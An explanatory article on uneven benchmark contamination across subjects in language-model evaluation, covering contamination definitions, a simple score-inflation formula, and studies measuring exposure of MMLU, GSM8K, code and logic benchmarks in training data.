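# Uneven benchmark contamination across subjects and its effect on capability comparisons

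## What contamination is, and how it distorts comparisons between subjects

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. MMLU holds thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. GSM8K holds word problems in school arithmetic, and MATH holds problems from mathematics competitions. People use the scores to rank models within a subject and to say which subjects AI is good at and where it is improving fastest.

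Many of these tests are public. Their questions, and often the answers, are on the open web, where AI developers collect much of the text they use to train their models. Contamination occurs when training data contains test questions, their answers, or close equivalents. A model trained on a question may answer it from memory, which raises its score without making it any better at questions that were not in its training data.

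Contamination can distort comparisons between subjects when it raises some subjects' scores more than others. Exposure, the share of a test's items that appeared in a model's training data, differs from subject to subject. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searched web-scale training text for test items, found levels that vary by domain. So part of an apparent difference in ability between, say, mathematics and history may be a difference in exposure.

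### How test questions reach a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text across very large collections of writing and code. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, human or automatic ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. Anthropic (2026) says the training data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 included public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

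Test items can enter a model's training data in several ways. A web crawl may pick up the benchmark's own files. It may also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat the problems, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out. Post-training sets may contain questions modelled on a benchmark, and some developers may add test items on purpose. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, describe two less obvious routes. Researchers who test a commercial chatbot type the questions into it, and the company may later train on what users typed. A model that learns from another model's output can also pick up test material that the first model had memorised.

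Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date after which they say they collected no training data. A benchmark older than the cutoff may be in the data, while questions that first appeared after it should not be. Zhang and Stadie (2026) treat these dates as approximations in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can seldom check directly whether it contains a benchmark.

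### What counts as contamination

Researchers define contamination differently. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines it as any leak that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. The leak may cover all or part of the test, and the items may appear word for word, in paraphrase, without their context or with extra material around them. The definition excludes general knowledge of the language, practice on the same kind of task from other sources and, usually, test inputs without their answers. Sainz and colleagues do count exposure to inputs alone, which they call raw-text contamination, and distinguish it from annotation contamination, where the model also sees the answers. They also count exposure to the guidelines that human annotators followed when they labelled the test.

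A newer scheme sorts cases by the safeguard that fails. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, name five types:

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | A benchmark's files in a web crawl | Keeping the test private; filtering training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | A private medical test built on published case reports | Tracking sources; questions that combine several sources |
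| Temporal | The later outcome that settles the item | A question that asks for a prediction of a gene's role, after the discovery | Questions still open at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow | New word problems on a familiar template | Changing names and numbers; generating new items |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A model with web access that finds the answer key | Isolating the test; reading the model's logs |

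In its narrow and most common sense, contamination means only the direct type, and that is the only type that a private test set prevents. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 model releases and evaluation papers, and no document addressed all five. (The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the finer counts deserve less trust.)

Under their scheme, prior access to information counts as contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the ability the test is meant to measure. This condition matters a great deal for comparisons between subjects.

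### The GPT-3 analysis of 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes an early attempt to measure contamination at scale. The researchers had meant to remove all benchmark items from the model's training text, but a bug left some of the overlaps in, and retraining would have cost too much. So they tried to estimate how much the remaining overlaps had changed the scores.

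"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" flagged a test item if it shared a run of roughly 13 consecutive words with the pretraining data. It then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged items with its score on the full test. More than half of the items were flagged in a quarter of the benchmarks. Yet in most cases the two scores barely differed, and benchmarks with more overlap did not show larger differences.

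Some of the overlap was harmless. In three reading-comprehension tests, the method flagged over 90% of the items, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, had substantial genuine contamination, but the model's score on the clean items was within half a percent of its score on the whole test.

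The paper marked two results with an asterisk. On Winograd, a set of pronoun puzzles, GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean items, and 132 of the puzzles did appear in the training text, though in a different format. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell by 3 points on the clean items. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall, so Brown and colleagues suspected, but could not prove, that the copied items were simply easier. The reassuring results are open to a similar doubt, because clean items that happened to be easier would hide real inflation. Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely because many of the differences were close to zero.

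What a model met in training and what its score gained from the meeting are evidently separate quantities, and any correction needs both.

### A simple model of an inflated score

Let p be a model's accuracy on unseen questions, c the exposed share of the test's items, and m the chance that exposure turns a wrong answer into a right one. Exposure adds nothing on questions that the model would have answered correctly anyway. It can help only on the remaining 1 − p, and there only if the item was exposed and the memory works. So:

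observed score = p + c·m·(1 − p)

The second term is the inflation. With p = 60%, c = 40% and m = 0.5, it is 8 points, so the measured score is 68%. Zhang and Stadie derive a formula of the same form for forecasting tests, in which inflation is the room for error multiplied by a factor for how much of the leaked outcome the model used.

What the formula implies depends on the comparison one wants to make.

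If two models have the same c and m in a subject, the formula shrinks the gap between them by the factor 1 − c·m but keeps their order. This seems to be roughly what happens on older public benchmarks. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original wording of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean identical, and no model moved more than three places. In their simulation, the ranking didn't change much until half of the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half of the items. Of the differences they observed in the real models, 95% were 3.5 points or less, and the largest was one model's 16-point advantage on GSM8K.

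That is good news for leaderboards, at least for the generation of models in the study (Llama 2 and 3, Qwen1.5 and their contemporaries), but it does not carry over to comparisons between subjects. Xiao and Cheng note that their method cannot detect contamination that raises all models' scores equally. Such contamination does not change rankings within a subject. But if every model gained 10 points from exposure in mathematics and 2 in history, a comparison of mathematics with history would be off by 8 points, even though both leaderboards would stay in the right order.

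When comparing one model's scores in two subjects, equal inflation cancels out. If both scores are 5 points too high, the difference between them is still right. But equal exposure inflates the score more in the harder subject, because memorization can correct more answers that the model would otherwise get wrong. With c = 30% and m = 0.5, a subject with a true accuracy of 80% gains 3 points, while one at 40% gains 9. A true gap of 40 points shows up as 34, and the model looks more evenly skilled than it is. This comparison is unreliable even without contamination, since 80% on a law test and 70% on a physics test are not on a common scale of difficulty.

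The third comparison, between rates of improvement, looks safer. Each subject serves as its own baseline, so a fixed difference in difficulty matters less. But exposure need not stay fixed. Suppose that true accuracy rises from 60% to 65% in both mathematics and history between an older model and a newer one, with m = 0.5 throughout, and that exposure grows much faster in mathematics:

| | True accuracy (p) | Exposure (c) | Inflation | Observed score |
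|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, older model | 60% | 5% | 1.0 point | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, newer model | 65% | 40% | 7.0 points | 72.0% |
| History, older model | 60% | 10% | 2.0 points | 62.0% |
| History, newer model | 65% | 15% | 2.6 points | 67.6% |

The observed gain is 11 points in mathematics and about 5.6 in history, so mathematics seems to be improving about twice as fast, though the true gains are equal. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the general effect, in which the apparent rate of progress on a contaminated benchmark diverges from the rate of progress in the underlying skill.

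A little algebra separates the two things going on here. Writing 1 for the older model and 2 for the newer:

observed gain = (1 − c₁·m) × true gain + m·(c₂ − c₁)·(1 − p₂)

The second term is the contribution of rising exposure, which accounts for about 6.1 of the 11 points in mathematics. The first term implies that if exposure is high but constant, the test understates progress, because the newer model solves some of the questions that the older one had only remembered. At a steady 40% exposure, a true gain of 5 points would show up as 4. Even heavy contamination therefore makes a subject's progress look too fast only if exposure, or the benefit from it, is growing.

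### What the model assumes

The main assumption, that exposure is unrelated to difficulty, is probably false in many cases. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, suggests that easy items are more likely to recur online because they tend to be shorter and to follow a template. The opposite is also possible, since a notoriously hard competition problem might attract pages of discussion.

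Inflation also depends on whether the exposed items are easy or hard. Suppose that, without contamination, a model would get 90% of the easy half of a test right and 30% of the hard half, for 60% overall. If 40% of all items are exposed and m = 0.5, the formula gives 8 points of inflation. If all the exposed items are easy, the true figure is 2 points, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. If they are all hard, it is 14 points. Two subjects with the same average accuracy and the same measured exposure could therefore differ by 12 points in inflation alone.

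The formula also treats m as one number, but the experiments that bear on it give very different values. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. Repetition alone moved m from near 0 to near 1. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, and long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones.

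*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in larger models under tighter control. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each had four possible answers, and the correct one was identified only in a private key. One copy of a model was trained on the keys to half of the tasks and a second copy on the keys to the other half, so every task had both an exposed and an unexposed result. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a base near 25%, the level expected from guessing. With c = 1 for the exposed tasks, this gives an m of roughly 0.04 to 0.14, even though the training data repeated each key 32 times.

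Neither subject was consistently more affected than the other. Mistral 7B gained 7.2 points in Python and 3.2 in SQL, while Gemma 4 31B gained 4.3 in Python and 10.7 in SQL. So m has no fixed value for each subject, and a correction that fits one model may be wrong for another.

In the worked example, the difference between the two observed gains is proportional to m, so using m = 0.1 instead of 0.5 reduces the apparent lead of mathematics from 5.4 points to 1.1. A large rise in exposure is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a large distortion.

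The formula also rests on two smaller assumptions. The first is that exposure never turns a right answer wrong, which is reasonable as a first approximation. The second is that training on test items does not change p, so the model gets no better at questions it has not seen. The second needs more scrutiny, because models also learn a subject by training on its material.

### When wide coverage is real ability

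The web holds a great deal of worked mathematics and code. A model trained on it that solves problems nobody had posed before is good at mathematics, even though the skill came from abundant training text, so the benefit belongs in p. Coverage becomes a confound when it raises the score on the test's own items but not on others like them. Testing the model on unseen questions of the same content and difficulty shows whether the gain carries over.

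The gains that Schaeffer and colleagues produced fail this test. When they reworded the MATH problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell back to those of models that had not been trained on the problems, so the entire gain was inflation.

Rewording questions alone can mislead, though. In Singh's experiment, exposure to the questions still raised scores by 3.2 to 10.3 points after paraphrasing, almost as much as with the original wording. The gain could not reflect new ability, because the models had learned an arbitrary answer key that no skill could have supplied. To count as unseen, a question must require a fresh solution, which a reworded old question (a semantic duplicate) may not.

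Practice on similar tasks lies somewhere in between. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models, adjusting for the compute used to pretrain each one. Models trained after November 2023 led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Both leads disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same further training on similar tasks. This effect can occur without any leaked questions. A reader comparing raw scores by subject would still have seen a much bigger advance in mathematics than in general knowledge, when the main difference was how much the newer models had practised for each kind of test.

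Such practice does not confound a comparison of skill at GSM8K-style problems if the newer models also do better on new problems of that style. The wider claim that they are better at mathematics needs wider evidence. Anthropic's handling of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles about inferring rules, separates practice from memory. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic trained the model on the public puzzles, including the public test set, but reports scores from a semi-private set on which it did not train. Practice may well have raised those scores, but memory of particular answers should not have.

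The line between learning and contamination also falls in different places in different subjects. Suppose a history question asks when two states signed a treaty. A model that learned the date from an encyclopedia has the knowledge the question tests, but a model that only remembers the letter of the correct option from a copy of the test does not. A genetics question might ask a model to work out from older evidence which gene causes a disease. If the model has read the paper that announced the discovery, it can skip the reasoning, so a correct answer is no evidence that it could have done it. The encyclopedia and the paper are both source documents rather than copies of the test, but training on the first is ordinary learning and training on the second is a leak.

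## How much test material from each subject appears word for word in training text

The formula for inflation starts from c, the exposed share of a test. Researchers can estimate c if they can search the training text for the test's questions. *Infini-gram mini* is a search index that stores a text collection at 44% of its original size and lets users count every occurrence of any string. Its final version covers 83 terabytes of internet text. Its developers used it to look for 24 benchmarks in public collections of the kind that AI companies use.

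### How the matching works

The method cuts a question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at each word, and looks up every piece in the collection. The question's match score, η, is the share of pieces that occur there at least once:

η = pieces found ÷ all pieces

A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% to just under 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. For example, if 34 of a question's 40 pieces occur in the collection, η is 85% and the question is dirty. A benchmark's contamination rate is the percentage of its questions that are dirty.

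The match must be exact, including capitalization, so a small formatting change can hide a copy, and a reworded question is missed entirely. Conversely, the matched pieces need not come from the same page, so a short question made of common phrases can score highly without appearing anywhere as a test question.

For most benchmarks the researchers searched for the questions, but for reading-comprehension tests they searched for the passages. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a match may mean only that the collection includes the Wikipedia article. The GPT-3 team had found matches of this kind in its reading tests.

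### Rates by subject

The table gives the percentage of dirty items in selected benchmarks. The Pile is a text collection from 2020. DCLM is a larger one, filtered from about a decade of web crawls up to 2022. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates in six crawls from the first half of 2025, taken from the researchers' online bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*.

| Group | Benchmark | Pile | DCLM | 2025 crawls |
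|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 9.0–13.5 |
| | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7–2.7 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7–74.2 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6–8.2 |
| | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3–40.0 |
| Code | HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.6 |
| | MBPP | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0–1.8 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Commonsense | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 3.1–11.9 |
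| | HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.1 |
| Reading | SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5–33.0 |

In DCLM, general knowledge and school science benchmarks are heavily exposed, while mathematics and code benchmarks are almost clean. A model trained on DCLM alone would get much more help from exact copies on MMLU than on GSM8K. But benchmarks within a group differ as much as the groups do. MMLU and GPQA both test academic knowledge, yet their rates of exact copies in DCLM are 27.7% and zero, respectively. Where the questions came from and how long they have been online seem to matter at least as much as the subject.

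By 2025, mathematics benchmarks no longer appeared free of contamination. The contamination rate for GSM8K was 0.7% in the April crawl, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. MGSM, which reuses GSM8K problems, reached 72.8% in the same May crawl. The rate for AIME 2024 was 40% in both April and May, though the test has only 30 problems, so this represents 12 items.

Each crawl is a separate sample of the web, and developers pool many of them, so a drop from one crawl to the next doesn't mean that exposure fell. Anyone who trained on the whole May crawl would have had at least 74% of GSM8K in the data, whatever the other crawls contained. Exposure to GSM8K could thus have risen from almost nothing for a model trained on text up to 2022 to three quarters for one trained on text up to mid-2025. Exposure to MMLU was already above a quarter at the start. If developers did not filter the copies out, and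 the copies helped, mathematics would appear to have improved faster than it did.

The low figures for code describe web pages, not collections of source code. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 entries from 23 contributors. It lists HumanEval and MBPP as present in The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub, and GSM8K and MATH as present in Proof-Pile-2, a collection for training models in mathematics. Adding such collections to ordinary web text raises exposure in code and mathematics in particular. The entries use different methods and include any overlap above zero, so they cannot support a ranking of subjects, but they are evidence that code benchmarks have entered training data.

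The 80% threshold also makes code look less contaminated than a looser threshold would. In the January 2025 crawl, *Infini-gram mini* classed none of the 880 LiveCodeBench problems as dirty but 188 as suspicious. Counting suspicious items as exposed raises LiveCodeBench's rate from zero to 21%, not far below MMLU's 26% under the same rule. Some of those partial matches may be stock phrases from programming contests, and others may be the real problems with different formatting.

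### Where the copies came from

The researchers traced several matches back to their web pages and found four kinds of source. Some benchmark questions originally came from the web, such as those in AIME 2024, which came from a site that publishes the competition's problems. Other datasets and online quizzes reuse benchmark questions. Blog posts and papers quote them as examples, which is how a GPQA question got into the January 2025 crawl. Some MMLU questions also appear on websites that list multiple-choice questions in the same field.

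How much a copied test item helps a model depends on whether the answer appears with it. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o-mini to sort the dirty items by their surrounding text. In DCLM, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer exactly as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without any correct answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. GSM8K accounts for some of the change, because most of its matches in that crawl came from a dataset that replaces correct solutions with deliberately flawed ones to test whether models can spot the errors. The bulletin does not identify the source of the much larger May figure for GSM8K. If it was the same dataset, three quarters of GSM8K was exposed, but in a form that may have helped models very little.

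Developers can also introduce copies themselves, sometimes in only one subject. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a check for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a training set and its tests in logic, mathematics and commonsense. The check flagged 175 of 450 logic questions (38.9%) and no mathematics or commonsense questions. The developers had drawn the logic test and some of the training data from the same pool of problems, and their script had skipped that pool because they assumed that only the test used it. Removing the flagged questions changed the scores of individual model versions by between 0.7 and 22.2 points.

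### The choice of rule and denominator

Other projects apply looser or stricter rules, and some report overlap as a share of the training corpus, which makes it look low. Comparing scores requires the share of the test instead. *FLUX* (2026) reports that 243 of about 62 million documents searched overlapped with a benchmark, and calls this rate, about four in a million, negligible relative to the size of the corpus. The search matched 322 MMLU items, which would be about 2% of the roughly 14,000 questions in the full test if the items are all different.

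*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) treats MMLU's overlap with training text as less serious than *Infini-gram mini* does. It flags any item that shares one run of 13 words with the corpus, and it attributes MMLU's matches in one educational web collection to encyclopedic passages, not leaked answers. The two findings are compatible because a single 13-word match can come from an ordinary textbook sentence, while a question with 80% of its pieces in the corpus is much more likely to appear there as a question.

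The same project also deleted every matching row from DCLM, 0.13% of 630 million, and retrained a model with 1.34 billion parameters on what remained. The data-selection method under study kept its advantage, so the copies had not caused it. This test is more informative than counting matches, but few teams can afford to retrain a model for this purpose, and most have to infer the effect of exposure from models that already exist.

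### Estimated performance gain

A count of matches cannot show how much they raised a score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) varied model size, the amount of training and the number of copies of test material. They challenge the assumption that a small amount of contamination invalidates a benchmark result.

An earlier study tried to judge the matching rules themselves by their effect on scores. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, examined seven models from two families, Llama 1 and Pythia, that are now several generations old. They had access to the text on which each family had trained. Their method, ConTAM, compares matching rules by a quantity called the estimated performance gain:

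estimated performance gain = score on all items − score on clean items

If the flagged items are exactly as hard as the others, the score on clean items equals p, and the gain equals the inflation term c·m·(1 − p). Brown and colleagues had made the same subtraction for GPT-3 and mostly found little. Singh and colleagues suspected that the usual rules were sorting items badly, so they compared four ways of scoring how much of an item appears in the training text. Each starts from shared runs of at least n tokens (words or parts of words):

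- **N-gram match:** the share of the item's n-token runs that occur in the training text.
- **Token match:** the share of its tokens that lie inside any such run.
- **Token extend:** the same share, after extending each match as far as it will go, with the option of skipping over a few mismatched tokens.
- **Longest match:** the share of tokens in the single longest match.

The last rule did best overall, finding a statistically significant gain for 54 of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, against 33 to 37 for the others. It was also the only one to find any gain on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP. The other rules add up short fragments from unrelated documents, and in word problems many of these are meaningless, such as "a mosaic with chips of". Setting the minimum run length below the customary 13 tokens also worked better, because a minimum above eight missed items on which the models had an advantage.

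Each rule gives an item a score between 0 and 1, and items above a chosen threshold count as contaminated. The measured effect shrinks if the threshold is too low, because chance matches fill the flagged group, or too high, because real copies stay in the clean group and raise its score. Singh and colleagues chose a threshold for each model and benchmark at the point where the gain was largest relative to its standard error. For the largest Llama 1 model (65 billion parameters), the best threshold for longest match was 0.05 on Big Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 0.08 on MMLU, 0.10 on HumanEval and 0.22 on MATH, so a single threshold for all subjects would have sorted the items in some of these tests badly.

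On some benchmarks, partial matches helped larger models but not smaller ones. One GSM8K question involves 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the Llama training text contained a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. A single question is weak evidence, but the overall pattern on GSM8K was similar.

These thresholds are far below the 80% in *Infini-gram mini*, so the results differ. Singh and colleagues found substantial contamination of HumanEval in the Pile, while *Infini-gram mini* found no dirty items in the same text. Calling a code benchmark "0% contaminated" or "heavily contaminated" therefore means little without the rule used to count an item as contaminated.

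The estimated gains from contamination for the 65-billion-parameter Llama model were 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on Big Bench Hard and at least 10 on MMLU. For the larger Pythia models, they ranged from about 2 to 8 points. The Pythia models showed no significant gain on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP, even though the most lenient settings could flag up to about 90% of a test as contaminated.

There are reasons to think that the larger figures are too high. Choosing the rule and threshold with the strongest effect favours large estimates. And the subtraction does not separate memory from difficulty. Suppose that, without any exposure, a model would score d points higher on the flagged items than on the clean ones, and let p_f be its unexposed accuracy on the flagged items. Then:

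estimated performance gain = c·d + c·m·(1 − p_f)

With c = 50%, d = 20 points and m = 0, the estimated gain is 10 points and the inflation is zero. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that searching through many rules could favour those that flag easy items. Their best rule may have this problem, because a run of eight tokens makes up a larger share of a short question, and short questions are often easier.

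### MMLU questions in the OLMo data

In *GAPERON* (2025), Godey, Antoun and colleagues studied MMLU by subject group and searched for its questions in the public training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They found exact copies of 1% of the questions in the data for OLMo-1 and 24% in the data for OLMo-2. One source was an educational website that carries a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. The site is included in DCLM, a dataset used to train OLMo-2.

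Filtering may have contributed to the increase. Developers use automatic classifiers to pick "high-quality" pages from web crawls, and Godey and colleagues tested how four of them rank benchmark questions. They mixed 35 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA, each a separate document with its solution, into 99,965 web pages. The classifier behind DCLM ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% would make each leaked item about 20 times as common in the remaining text. Real copies are often part of longer pages, so the effect on them may be weaker. Still, a filter that favours short questions with worked answers will keep more test material from subjects that are tested in that form.

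Godey and colleagues then split MMLU into questions with and without an exact match in OLMo-2's training data, and compared ten models on the two sets. The table shows how many points higher six of the models scored on the matched questions. The last row is the unweighted average for all ten.

| Model | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +5.8 | +11.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
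| Llama-3.1-8B | +10.9 | +14.2 | −1.1 | +3.1 | +8.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | +2.1 | +8.7 | −1.0 | +4.2 | +6.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.5 | +7.1 | −6.6 | +4.9 | +5.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | +5.1 | +5.8 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +5.1 |
| GAPERON-Young-8B | +2.5 | +7.2 | +2.6 | +5.3 | +6.2 |
| Average of ten | +5.3 | +7.5 | −1.7 | +3.7 | +6.0 |

Every model did better overall on the matched questions, including models that other organisations had trained on different data. Those models may have seen the same questions, since most developers start from the same public web and a quiz site in one corpus is probably in others. But the matched questions may be easier, or may concern facts that appear often in ordinary text.

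If copies in OLMo-2's data were the main cause, OLMo-2 should stand out. On MMLU, its gap is 6.2 points, barely above the average of 6.0 for the other nine models. Its gap is clearly larger only in the humanities, at 11.0 points against 7.1. OLMo-2 stands out more on HellaSwag, where the researchers looked for the correct continuation as well as the sentence before it and found 19% of the items from the how-to site WikiHow. The small OLMo-2 model scored 4.3 points higher on those items than on all WikiHow items, while the other seven models averaged 1.6 points higher. The difference of 2.7 points is a fairer guess at the effect of exact copies on OLMo-2's score than the full 4.3, though it will be too low if the other models had seen some of the same pages.

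The GAPERON team continued training one version of its model, Garlic, on a mixture that included the benchmarks' test sets, which contain both the matched and the unmatched questions. The researchers expected Garlic's gap to shrink, but it grew to 8.5 points. They suggest that Garlic memorised the matched questions more easily because those questions had already appeared in its training data. A difference in difficulty between the two halves would also leave a gap after both had leaked. OLMo-1, which is not among the ten models, might help to separate the two explanations. Its training data held copies of so few questions that, if it showed the same gap, difficulty would be the more likely cause.

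The average gap within the four subject groups is 3.7 points, compared with 6.0 overall, so some of the overall gap probably arises because matched questions are more common in groups where models score well anyway. The same can happen within a group, because its subjects also vary in difficulty.

Even if memory explained the whole gap, it would add only about 1.5 points to OLMo-2's total, because the model scores 6.2 points higher on the 24% of questions with a match than on the rest. If the matched share were also 24% within each subject group, the average gaps would add 1.8 points in the humanities and subtract 0.4 in the social sciences, distorting a comparison between the two by about 2 points. The true effect could be larger, because the search misses copies with different formatting, and those copies raise the score on questions counted as unmatched.

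### An audit of all 57 MMLU subjects

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* examines individual subjects. Its first experiment searched the live web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. It flagged a question if the top five search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word runs. This measures whether a question is easy to find online, which makes exposure likely but does not establish it for any particular model.

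The paper reports a contamination rate of 13.8% overall and 66.7% in philosophy, the highest of any subject. With only nine questions per subject, the philosophy rate represents six questions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 88%. Anatomy is second with five contaminated questions, just one fewer than philosophy, so ranking subjects from samples this small mostly reflects noise.

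Pooling the subjects into four categories gives rates of 18.1% in STEM, 12.7% in professional subjects, 12.1% in the social sciences and 10.3% in the humanities. Even after pooling, differences of this size could easily arise by chance (a chi-squared test on the counts gives p ≈ 0.23). The humanities rate also depends heavily on philosophy, which accounts for six of the 12 flagged humanities questions.

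The paper then estimates that contamination adds 5.4 points to accuracy in STEM and 3.0 in the humanities. It attributes the method to Singh and colleagues but does not subtract one score from another, as they did. It multiplies three numbers:

estimated gain = accuracy × contamination rate × 0.4

The estimate uses the same factor of 0.4 for every category, so it doesn't measure how exposure affected any model. The paper's formula also wrongly gives a larger gain to a more accurate model, which has fewer errors for memory to correct. With the paper's figures for STEM (74% accuracy and 18.1% exposure) and m = 0.4, the formula for inflation gives about 2 points instead of 5.4.

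In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects, and six models answered both versions. In one kind of rewrite, descriptions replaced the names of key people and things. Accuracy on these fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, 13.5 in computer science, 8.3 in biology, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. These results conflict with the first experiment, although the paper presents them as agreeing. STEM ranked highest in the first experiment, but the three STEM subjects in the second lost 9 points on average, less than half the loss in law. The second experiment included no social science.

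The paper links law and ethics to high contamination by citing the rates for accounting, philosophy and moral disputes. But the questions that GPT-4o rewrote came from professional law and moral scenarios, and neither is on the paper's list of the 15 most contaminated subjects. The results of the second experiment are also inconsistent. Both tables give 54.5% for the rewritten questions, but the table by model gives 61.5% for the originals, an average drop of 7.0 points, while the table by subject gives 66.0%, an average drop of 11.5.

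The third experiment, which hid parts of a question and asked models to fill them in, ranked the four categories in the same order as the first. Two unrelated rankings of four categories would be identical one time in 24. But both experiments used the same 513 questions, so if the sample happened to include unusually well-known STEM questions, they would affect both rankings.

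## Reworded questions and subject-specific practice in training

Searches for exact copies of test questions miss training text that rewords a question, translates it into another programming language or includes it in a broader problem. A model can also improve on a test by training on the same kind of task, without training on any version of the test's questions. Mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, are better suited to both kinds of preparation than history or law.

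Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. They used Olmo 3 because its developers publish the data. They searched for four tests:

- **MBPP:** short Python exercises that a beginner could solve.
- **CodeForces:** 468 problems from programming contests.
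- **MuSR:** 250 murder mysteries, each a long story with two suspects.
- **ZebraLogic:** 1,000 grid puzzles in which the solver works out from clues which attributes belong together.

### How the search works

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. The two need not share any wording, and the training text may pose a more general problem. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that turns a nested list into a single plain list. The researchers found a function in Olmo 3's training data that does the same job with different code and a different description.

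The search had four steps:

1. The researchers took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total, and cut it into chunks.
2. A language model converted each chunk and each test item into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions.
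3. For each test item, the researchers ranked the chunks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings a and b point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

   cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

4. For MBPP and CodeForces, they took candidates from the top 0.1% of matches in each of five training datasets, either the closest 100 or a random 100. One language model (Gemini 3 Flash) judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and a stronger one (Gemini 3 Pro) rechecked the pairs that the first had accepted.

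The judging step is necessary because two texts can cover the same topic without posing the same problem. The share of candidates that were true duplicates rose from almost zero at the lowest similarities to 60–85% at similarities above 0.8.

### How many test items had duplicates

| Test | Skill | Items with a duplicate | Kind of duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Basic programming | 100% | Semantic |
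| CodeForces | Contest programming | 75.9% | Semantic |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | At least 49.5% | Mostly exact |
| MuSR | Reasoning about a story | 0% | None found |

Spiesberger and colleagues regard the two figures for code as lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates. When they compared its verdicts with their own labels for 190 pairs, they found that it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other.

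The figures could also be too high, because a problem counts as duplicated if even one of its many candidates passes. If a judge wrongly accepted 1.4% of non-duplicates and its errors were independent, about 76% of problems with 100 candidates each would get a "duplicate" through error alone. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in the check against human labels, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on how many of these errors the second judge caught.

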